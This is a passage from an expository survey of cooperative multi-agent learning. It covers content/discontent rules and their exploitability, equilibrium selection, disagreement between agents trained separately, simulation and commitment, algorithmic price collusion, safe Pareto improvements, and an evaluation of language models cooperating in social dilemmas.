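The proof requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that any group of agents can always change the payoff of an agent outside it. Discontent then spreads, because a discontent agent keeps changing its action until another agent's payoff changes and that agent becomes discontent too. Without interdependence, some agents could settle on actions that hurt others without any effect on their own payoffs.

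The guarantee can also take a very long time to apply. With two agents, c = 2 and ε = 0.01, a content agent experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. With ten agents and the same ε, c must be at least 10, so a content agent experiments at most about once in 10²⁰ rounds.

The outcome doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperate most of the time, although either could get 0.8 by defecting. The rule has no policy for punishing defectors, and when one agent defects, the other usually just starts acting at random. This matters when the agents have different owners who can replace their agent's rule, but not when one company owns the whole wind farm.

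### What one agent can do to the rest

Shah and Marden studied what happens when every agent except one follows the content/discontent rule. If the exception always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent following the rule gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting. It can't observe the harm to the other agent, so it learns to defect, and welfare falls from 1 to 0.8. If the exception acts at random, the others stay discontent and visit all outcomes equally often.

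With three agents, one agent's fixed action can stop the other two from helping each other. In Shah and Marden's example, the third agent's fixed action stops the first agent's payoff from depending on the second agent. The first agent then chooses an action that gives it 0.1 over one that gives it 0, even though the other action would let the second agent get 0.9. No completely uncoupled rule can avoid such mistakes in every game, because the first agent would observe the same payoffs if the second agent's 0.9 were 0, in which case its choice would be right for the group.

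If one agent pursues its own interest, it can do better by being less willing than the others to accept a low payoff. Shah and Marden add a parameter b, between 0 and 1, and let an agent become content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), so an agent with a higher b is less likely to be content with a low payoff. The group then maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, with each agent's weight proportional to its b. If the first agent uses b = 1 and the second uses b = 1/2, the first agent's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the first agent defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, so the group settles on the outcome where the first agent defects alone.

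In this game the manipulation works only if the first agent's weight is more than 5/3 times the second's. A designer can prevent it by giving every agent b = 1, since no agent can then use a higher value. Always defecting doesn't help an agent either, because the other agent learns to defect too and both get 0.2.

But Shah and Marden found a different algorithm that still exploits the rule. It never experiments while content, but it becomes discontent on its own, much sooner when its payoff is low. With the settings in their example and ε = 0.01, it abandons mutual cooperation about once every three rounds, but defecting against a cooperator only about once every 840 rounds. The other agent's payoff keeps changing unless the exploiter stays content, so the other agent rarely stays content in any other outcome. As ε approaches 0, the only outcome that remains likely is the one where the exploiter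 gets 0.8 and the other agent gets 0.

### Why the weakness is general

Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule has both of these properties:

- if every agent follows the rule, it leads them only to outcomes with the highest welfare, in every finite interdependent game;
- in every such game, no agent can raise its long-run payoff by switching to another completely uncoupled rule.

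The proof starts with any rule that has the first property. The first agent keeps using this rule but alters each payoff before feeding it in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent could alter the payoffs as follows.

| Outcome | First agent's true payoff | Altered payoff | Second agent's payoff | Altered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| **Only the first defects** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
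| **Only the second defects** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Both defect** | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The agents now behave exactly as they would in a game with the altered payoffs. Since the rule maximises welfare in every game, it must lead them to the outcome whose altered payoffs total 0.9. The first agent's true payoff there is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

If both owners use the trick, the altered total is 0.9 whenever exactly one agent defects. Under the content/discontent rule, the agents would then spend half their time in each of the two outcomes where only one defects, and average 0.4 each. The choice between honesty and distortion is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an owner gets 0.8 if only it distorts, 0.5 if neither does, 0.4 if both do and 0 if only the other does.

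The theorem applies only to rules that must work in every interdependent game. A rule written for one known game can have both properties. For example, an agent that knows the payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma can recognise a defection because it gets 0 for cooperating, so it can play grim trigger using only its own payoffs. Two such agents cooperate, and if one switches to defecting, it ends up with 0.2 a round.

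The theorem also shows only that some agent gains in some game. An owner who wants to gain deliberately must know enough about the game to choose a suitable distortion. The exploiting algorithm's settings must also fit the agent's highest payoff and the smallest gap between its payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover agents that observe one another or exchange messages, or rules designed for less than the highest welfare. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination may make learning more robust.

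### Aiming for the best equilibrium

A less ambitious goal is to reach the equilibrium with the highest welfare. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes an earlier trial-and-error rule that brings agents to a pure equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) modifies that rule to select the best equilibrium.

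Under their rule, a content agent adopts an experiment only if it raises the agent's payoff. The agent becomes discontent only when its payoff stays below the benchmark for two rounds in a row in which it did not experiment. Agents therefore tend to leave outcomes where one of them could gain by switching. As before, discontent agents are more likely to settle when their payoffs are high, which favours the better equilibria.

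In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule leads to mutual defection. But if each round of learning is a whole repeated game with δ = 0.8, and agents choose between "always defect" and grim trigger, the rule favours mutual grim trigger, which gives each agent 10 points instead of 5. Adding grim trigger to the agents' options makes cooperation stable, and the learning rule selects it.

Pradelski and Young guarantee only that agents will be at such an equilibrium most of the time. They cite Yakov Babichenko's proof that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in all games.

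An agent gains less from distorting its payoffs here, because a distortion that preserves their order doesn't change which outcomes are pure equilibria. It can still affect which equilibrium the rule favours. Suppose one equilibrium gives the first agent 0.4 and the second 0.6, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The rule favours the first equilibrium, with a total of 1. If the first agent treats its 0.6 as 0.8, the second equilibrium appears to have a total of 1.1, so the rule favours that one instead.

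### Telling the others who is content

Agents can search faster if they tell one another whether they are content. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) does this with one-bit messages that every agent sends to all the others. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, extended the method to agents that can reach only their neighbours, over links that sometimes fail. Learning proceeds in phases of many rounds:

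1. Each agent picks an action at random for the phase. It mostly plays that action, but sometimes tries others to estimate what they would earn.
2. If another action would have earned noticeably more, the agent reports that it is discontent.
3. If not, it reports that it is content with a probability that rises with its payoff.
4. When an agent learns that everyone was content, it adds a point to the action it played in that phase.
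5. After a set number of phases, each agent permanently adopts its action with the most points.

Step 2 excludes outcomes that aren't equilibria, and step 3 makes unanimous reports most likely at the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Designers can measure welfare as the sum of payoffs or as their product, which favours more equal outcomes. They can also skip step 2 to search for the outcome with the highest welfare, but that outcome may not be stable.

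Each agent copes with missing links by keeping a table of everyone's reports from the last m phases and sharing it with its neighbours. It accepts a report only if all the tables that contain it agree, then takes a majority vote over successive versions. The table must cover enough phases for a report to cross the network.

Kiremitci and Sayin tested this on one randomly generated game with seven agents and three actions each. The game had three pure equilibria, and the outcome with the highest welfare wasn't one of them. They ran the method 50 times, each for a million phases of 250 rounds. Although some agents had no direct link and each link failed in 10% of phases, average welfare approached that of the best equilibrium. The method worked nearly as well with tables covering five phases as with full communication, but was slower and less consistent with tables covering three.

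The method needs 250 million rounds here partly because seven agents with three actions each have 2,187 joint actions. Each joint action comes up in only about 457 of the million phases, and even the best one doesn't always produce unanimous reports. The proof that the method works assumes that there is a single best equilibrium, that each phase is long enough to make payoff estimates essentially exact, and that the whole network is redrawn at random in every phase. In the simulation, however, the network kept the same underlying links throughout a run.

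Kiremitci and Sayin assume that every agent follows the method, but an agent could lie and report that it is discontent unless it gets the payoff of its favourite equilibrium. The others would then never see unanimous reports of contentment at the equilibria it wants to avoid. Once the agents have settled on an equilibrium, none gains much by changing its action alone, but each has a reason to influence which equilibrium they reach.

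### Agents that don't share the convention

Rules like these also assume that the agents were built to work together. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask whether an outsider can cooperate with a population whose members already cooperate with each other. They assume that each member learns well enough to have low regret, and that any two members together do about as well as they would in some good equilibrium.

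These assumptions aren't enough, because the members might begin each game with a secret handshake, a sequence of moves that shows each agent's type, and treat any agent that gets it wrong as a stranger. With two actions and a five-round handshake, an outsider that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of making the right moves. Counting both players' moves, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and each extra round quadruples that number.

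An outsider that has watched members play can do better. Loftin and colleagues propose that it imitate a member long enough to reach a good pattern of play, then commit to a strategy that makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner. The partner then cooperates out of self-interest, so the outsider doesn't have to imitate a member perfectly for the whole game.

### Searching for cooperation and the punishments to support it

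A designer with a simulator can look for a good equilibrium before deploying any agents. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give each agent a goal, such as crossing a junction before another car, and define its payoff as the probability of achieving it. Welfare is the agents' average payoff.

Their method first trains joint policies for different groups of agents, as if all the agents were cooperating, and ranks the results by welfare. Starting with the highest-ranked, it tests whether punishments can stabilise each joint policy. For every agent, it calculates the most that agent could achieve by deviating if all the others punished it. If no agent can gain more than a small margin, the method attaches the punishments to the policy and returns it. Otherwise, it tests the next policy.

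This is a practical version of the folk theorem, since the punishments make cooperation an additional equilibrium. However, the punishing agents minimise the deviator's payoff regardless of their own, so their threats may not be credible.

In the main example, a black car approaches a junction from the north, while a blue car, a green car and an orange car approach from the east, with the blue car in front. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, while the other three cars' goal is to cross before the black car. The blue car also has the goal of staying a car's length ahead of the two behind it. The four cars can't all achieve their goals, so the highest-ranked possibility is for the black car to wait while the other three cross.

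The method rejects this plan because the blue car has to leave a gap behind it, and the black car can slip into the gap without the others being able to stop it. The search eventually settles on an equilibrium in which the blue and black cars achieve their goals. Average welfare over ten runs was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for a method in which the agents learned in parallel. Under that method, an agent could raise its chance of success by about 22 percentage points by deviating.

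The search took about 12.6 million simulated steps with four cars and 62 million with five, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. It also requires access to every agent's goals and a simulator that can be restarted from any situation the search has already reached.

The method also doesn't always find the best equilibrium. In another version of the example, the blue car no longer has to keep its distance, so it could wait in the middle of the junction until the green and orange cars caught up, leaving no gap for the black car. Three cars would achieve their goals, and the black car couldn't gain by deviating. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that their method instead found a solution in which only two cars succeed, although the average welfare of 0.55 suggests that some runs did slightly better. The method didn't consider a policy of waiting in the junction,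 probably because it trains the cars together with a black car that cooperates, so the blue car has no reason to learn to block it.

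## Disagreement over which equilibrium to play, and harmful equilibria

A designer who builds every agent can give them all a rule that leads to the same equilibrium, but separate owners may train their agents for different good equilibria. Even agents that agree on an equilibrium can end up worse off than in the original game, or do well at the expense of people outside it.

### Two good equilibria that agents can miss

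*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two agents that want to attend the same concert.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both are efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Bach has the higher sum of payoffs (5 against 4), while Stravinsky is better for the worst-off agent (2 against 1). The agents could also choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. This maximises the product of their payoffs, a measure that John Nash proposed in 1950.

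Suppose the first owner trains its agent to maximise the sum of their payoffs and the second trains its agent to help whichever agent is worst off. The first agent goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0. If the owners swap principles, each agent goes to the concert the other prefers and both get 0 again, so selfishness isn't the cause.

Agents with no principle can do badly too. The game has a third equilibrium, in which the first agent chooses Bach two-thirds of the time and the second chooses it one-third of the time. They go to different concerts five times out of nine and average 4/3 and 2/3 points, so each gets less than if they had gone to either concert together.

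The problem is easier if the concerts are worth 3 and 2 to one agent and 2 and 3 to the other. A fair coin toss is then the best choice under every welfare function that treats the agents alike, so owners with different principles can still agree on it.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has many efficient equilibria, and the punishments that support them make disagreement more harmful. Suppose the first agent follows the five-round cycle described earlier, in which it defects twice while the other cooperates, but the second agent plays grim trigger. The first agent defects in the fourth round. The second responds by defecting in the fifth, which the first counts as a departure from the cycle. Both then defect forever, although each agent's policy belongs to an efficient equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues prove that in a class of repeated games, agents with different welfare functions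 can punish each other until neither gets more than its minmax payoff.

### Training agents separately

Most experiments on cooperation test agents that trained together, which researchers call self-play. Stastny and colleagues also tested cross-play, in which agents meet for the first time after training separately. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated version of the concert game, the Coin Game and an asymmetric version of it.

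In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Each agent can also collect a "disagreement coin" of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the sum of payoffs, while a welfare function that penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

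Some agents learned with LOLA, and others used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat in which the owner picks the welfare function. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the concert game separate runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

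The following scores are for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions. The agents in the last row and column accept either welfare function.

| | Sum | Inequality-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

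Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two pairings with different welfare functions, probably because only that pairing triggered punishment. An agent that maximises the sum treats its partner as defecting when the partner takes disagreement coins, and punishes it even if it takes them for the sake of equality. With the roles reversed, the sum-maximising agent doesn't take such coins, and its partner would tolerate it if it did, so nothing triggers punishment.

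### What flexibility costs

The agents that accept either welfare function start with one of them. If the other agent's moves fit a different welfare function on their list, they draw a new one from the list at random. They punish only when they detect real defection. In the concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

Flexibility has a price, because an agent that accepts several welfare functions ends up following the one that a stubborn partner insists on. The concert game shows what this means for the owners. If both agents are flexible and redraw until they match, they are equally likely to settle on either concert. Ignoring the rounds they lose on the way, the owners face this choice:

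| | Second is flexible | Second insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. This is a game of Chicken, so flexibility only moves the disagreement from the agents to their owners, who can at least talk before they deploy the agents.

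Agents can still disagree over which equilibrium to play even when they can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two owners whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot gives the owners 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. They get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each owner thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always insists on their own preferred slot. Both choices are sensible given what the owners believe, but the assistants fail to agree and both owners get nothing.

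### When an addition destroys a good equilibrium

Adding "defect" to a game in which two agents can only cooperate removes its good equilibrium, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2. In general, adding policies doesn't change the payoffs among the old ones, so no agent at an old equilibrium can gain by switching to another old policy. The equilibrium therefore survives exactly when no agent has a new policy that would earn it more against the others' current policies.

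Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, apply this test to the seemingly harmless option of simulating another agent. One agent, the simulator, can pay a cost c to learn exactly what the other will do, and then gives its best reply. An equilibrium of the original game survives if c is at least as large as the simulator's gain from this knowledge. If the other agent doesn't randomise, the simulator has nothing to learn, so the equilibrium survives for any c ≥ 0.

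If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other agent, simulation that takes few resources adds an equilibrium that is better for both. But simulation hurts both agents when cooperation depends on a secret. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two agents can start a business that earns them 100 points each. The second agent protects the money with a four-letter password, which the first can try to guess. A correct guess gives the first agent 200 points and the second −10, while a wrong guess sends the first agent to prison, at −999 points.

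There are about 457,000 possible passwords, so without simulation the first agent doesn't guess and the business goes ahead. With simulation, it can learn the password and steal, getting 200 − c points instead of 100, where c is the number of points deducted for simulating. The old equilibrium survives only if c is at least 100. If c is low enough, the second agent expects the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither agent gets the 100 points.

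### Options that hurt the agent that has them

An agent that faces no one else can't lose from having an extra option, because it can ignore it. In a game, the others may act differently because the option exists. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which the row agent may simulate the column agent:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the column agent whatever the row agent does. The row agent therefore plays Down and gets 2, while the column agent gets 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the row agent always simulates. The column agent then plays Right, because it knows that the row agent will see this and reply with Up. The row agent now gets 1 and the column agent gets 2. The row agent loses a point because simulating in effect lets the column agent move first.

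The old equilibrium passes the test because simulating against Left also earns the row agent 2 points. But if someone pays the row agent a small amount to simulate, simulating becomes the better reply and the old equilibrium disappears. The row agent then gets 1 point plus the payment.

A leader that can commit to a lottery does even better. Suppose the column agent commits to playing Left one-third of the time, and the row agent learns this but not the result of the draw. Up and Down then both give the row agent 2/3 of a point. If the column agent plays Right very slightly more often, Up becomes the better reply and the column agent gets almost 7/3. The row agent, as the follower, falls from 2 points to about 2/3. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) gives the exact conditions under which a follower in a game with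 two actions each does worse than in every equilibrium of the game without commitment.

Knowledge and commitment can support threats in the same way. In one game of Chicken, two drivers get −9 each if both go straight and 3 each if both swerve. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If the first driver always simulates the second, the second can safely go straight, because the first will see this and swerve. The threat of a crash works only because the first driver is certain to notice it. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each goes straight one time in six and averages about 2.7 points, so the first driver, who gets only 1 when simulating, may have been much better off without the simulation.

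A threat can also remove any benefit from simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers games in which the second agent sees the first agent's choice before it acts, and the first can simulate the second's policy but not its random draws. Adding simulation to these games never creates an equilibrium that improves the outcome for both. The second agent can respond as aggressively as possible to every choice except one, which holds the first agent to the payoff it could secure on its own. The first agent then has no reason to give up any payoff to simulate.

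The danger is greater when both agents can commit and each learns of the other's commitment too late. If two agents each bind themselves to demand 60% of the same resource, they can't both get it, and neither can back down. So although the ability to commit can stabilise cooperation, it can also make a bargaining failure permanent.

### Equilibria that hurt outsiders

So far, welfare has meant the sum of the agents' own payoffs, which leaves out everyone else. Suppose two sellers have no costs and can each charge either 2 or 4 points. Two buyers value the product at 5 points, and a third values it at 3. Everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales equally.

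| | Second charges 4 | Second charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First charges 4** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **First charges 2** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a high price counts as cooperation. If the game is repeated, grim trigger makes high prices an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. The sellers' total profit then rises from 6 points to 8, but the buyers' total gain falls from 7 to 2, because two of them pay more and the third stops buying. The equilibrium that is socially optimal for the sellers therefore lowers the combined total for sellers and buyers from 13 to 10.

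The tools that make cooperation stable work equally well for a cartel. A mediator could set both sellers' prices, or a contract could make a seller pay for undercutting the other.

Simple learners can find such an equilibrium without any of these tools. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one agent cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually raised them again. But the agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be impractical in a real market, so a company would have to train them in a simulation first.

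Evidence from real markets is less direct. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software, and they couldn't observe the programs' policies.

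Selfish learners often failed to cooperate in the experiments described earlier, and here that failure would protect buyers. A designer should therefore ask who an added equilibrium would harm before making it easier to reach.

### Making one equilibrium beat the others

Adding actions can also settle which equilibrium agents play. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) proves that a designer can pick any Nash equilibrium of a game and add actions that make it at least as good for every agent as any other remaining equilibrium. This holds when payoffs are bounded and any private information the agents have is independent.

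For an equilibrium without randomised choices, one new action called "report" is enough. An agent that reports a departure from the chosen equilibrium gets 1 point more than the highest payoff in the original game, and the agent it reports gets 1 point less than the lowest. An agent that reports without cause also gets this lowest payoff. If the designer chooses Stravinsky in the concert game, the result is:

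| | Bach | Stravinsky | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −1 |
| **Report** | 5, −1 | −1, 2 | −1, −1 |

Going to Bach together is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent could report the other and get 5. Going to Stravinsky together is still an equilibrium, because reporting there earns −1, and it is now the only one, even if the agents can randomise. The option to report changes the outcome even though nobody reports in this equilibrium.

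If the chosen equilibrium involves randomised choices, an agent can't tell from a single action whether another has departed from it, so the construction lets agents bet on what others will do. A correct bet rewards the agent that made it and punishes the agent whose action it predicted. The payoffs are set so that neither gains as long as everyone randomises as planned.

Geffner and Tennenholtz's method also protects the chosen equilibrium against groups that deviate together. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins equally, but any two can conspire to take 150 each. A new action, "betray", lets one conspirator take all 300. Each conspirator would now rather betray the other, so a conspiracy is no longer stable. The equilibrium is "semi-strong", which means that any group that gains by deviating from it contains a member who would gain more by deviating from the group's plan.

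A regulator could use the same method against a cartel by choosing the low-price equilibrium and adding a report action that makes high prices unstable. Competition authorities do something similar when they offer leniency to the first cartel member that reports the others.

This kind of enlargement comes very close to prescribing the outcome, because either agent can penalize the other for going to Bach, much as a planner could with a fine. It still satisfies the definition of an enlarged game, since the old payoffs apply if nobody reports. The designer must be able to enforce the new payoffs. The theorem doesn't require the chosen equilibrium to be fair or efficient, so the same construction could make Bach the only equilibrium, or remove cooperation from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by strengthening mutual defection.

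Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff about the new actions, since agents never use them in equilibrium. A bluff is unlikely to work on agents that learn by exploring, because they would try the actions and find that nothing happens.

### Improving the result without predicting it

A designer can also improve every possible outcome without choosing which equilibrium the agents play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed this for owners who send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that no owner ends up worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

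Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken above. The second driver has an extra action, "concede", which gives the first driver 8 points and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second driver, so it would never concede on its own. But the drivers can use this action if they make a joint commitment. Each writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they carry out the corresponding plan:

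| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery between both going straight and both swerving |
| **Only the first straight** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 |
| **Only the second straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4 |

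Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. An option that was better by 2 points is now better by 1, so each driver has the same best replies as before. Drivers who would have gone straight one time in six still write "straight" just as often, but they now average about 3.8 points instead of 2.7. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve could never agree on a fixed compromise, but both can accept this arrangement because neither can lose by it.

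The argument assumes that the agents play the new game as they would have played the old one. That is reasonable for agents that only compare expected payoffs, but it isn't guaranteed for learners, because some learning rules react to the size of payoffs as well as their order. Under the content/discontent rule, for example, an agent's chance of becoming content depends on the size of its payoff, so halving the payoff differences could change which outcome the group settles on.

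### Who chooses the improvement

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements that divide the gains differently, so agents can disagree about which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it for programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default policy and a set of alternatives that it would accept if the defaults led to a bad outcome. If the two sets overlap, the programs play an efficient outcome from the overlap; otherwise, they keep their defaults.

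DiGiovanni and colleagues show that an owner worried about weakening its bargaining position still has nothing to lose by accepting some compromises. These are improvements that raise the other agent's payoff no higher than the lowest payoff that agent gets in any efficient outcome. Accepting them doesn't give the other side a reason to hold out for more. If both owners do this, each agent gets at least its own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that is 1 point each instead of nothing.

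In the concert game, the lowest efficient payoffs are 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If the agents can draw lots together, they are guaranteed these payoffs, whatever they demand at first. The total is 3 of the 5 available points, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their method can't guarantee more in general. The proof also requires each owner to believe that the other won't punish its willingness to compromise, and the programs to share a rule for choosing from the overlap. Sharing a rule is easier than agreeing on an outcome, because an owner can adjust its set to compensate for a rule it doesn't like.

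Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often safe Pareto improvements exist in 350,000 two-agent games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per agent. In 7.5% of games, the agents could simply agree on one outcome that beats everything they might otherwise play. Arrangements like the one with the pieces of paper worked in 9% of games without payments and 46% with them. However, 71% of the improvements with payments could benefit only one of the agents. When both could gain, payments made bargaining harder because they gave the agents more ways to divide the gains.

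How much the designer prescribes the outcome therefore depends on the method. With a report action, the designer chooses the outcome. With a safe Pareto improvement, the agents' play determines who does better, and the designer or the owners choose only how to divide the additional gain. With programs that have overlapping sets, the owners make that choice too, but they are guaranteed less. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a designer choosing between whole games. If one game is sure to turn out better than another, the designer can prefer it without deciding which equilibrium the agents should play.

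A safe Pareto improvement is judged only by how it affects the agents. Two sellers in a price war could adopt one that replaces their worst outcomes with higher prices. Neither seller would be worse off, but buyers would pay more without having any say in the change.

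## What happens when language model agents are given these options

The reinforcement learners described so far needed separate training for each kind of addition, which made it hard to compare a mediator with a contract using the same agents. Language models make this comparison easier because a prompt can describe any game and any new option in ordinary words. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models with repetition, reputation systems, mediators and contracts.

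### Four dilemmas and six models

They used our usual Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games:

- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Both naming 5 gives them 5 each, but a player that switches to 4 gets 6, and the same temptation to undercut continues down to 2.
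- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives them 10 each. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share, they get 4 each.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. They get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if none do, but a contributor gets back only half of its own point.

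The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. The prompt left out the names of the games and labelled the actions A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

### Reputation among strangers

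Reputation works like repetition, but for agents that may never meet again. Partners change at random every round, and each agent sees a record of its new partner's earlier games. An agent that exploits its current partner can therefore lose the cooperation of later ones.

However, a simple record can mislead. A partner that defected in the last round may have exploited a cooperator, or it may have punished an agent that had exploited someone else. If others react to both in the same way, punishing a defector damages the punisher's reputation, so agents will prefer not to do it.

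Tewolde and colleagues solve this in theory with labels. Every agent starts as "good" and becomes "bad" permanently if it fails to cooperate when everyone else in its match is good. A good agent that defects against a bad one therefore stays good. Agents cooperate when everyone in the match is good and defect otherwise. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes cooperation stable when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

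To work out these labels, an agent has to know who its partner played, who those agents had played before, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues tested one reputation system that showed agents this longer record and another that showed only the partner's own games.

### One theorem for every mechanism

A combination of actions is a Pareto improvement on a Nash equilibrium if it gives every agent a higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any Pareto improvement on any Nash equilibrium of a single-round game, agents with a mediator or contracts can get the higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Agents can also do this with repetition or the longer reputation record if δ is high enough.

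The proof uses versions of grim trigger. With mediators, every agent proposes the same cooperative mediator, votes only for it and delegates to it. If a different mediator wins the vote, they all go back to the old equilibrium. With contracts, each agent that cooperates collects a large payment from every other agent, and the payments cancel when everyone cooperates.

For the shorter reputation record, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so it may depend on threats that agents would have no incentive to carry out. The same applies to repetition and reputation when agents see only a limited number of past rounds, and in the main experiments they saw three.

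Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and it is also subgame-perfect. The theorem gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another.

### How much the models cooperated

The mechanisms differed a lot in practice. The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The repetition and reputation mechanisms used δ = 0.8.

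| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, shorter record** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
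| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods.

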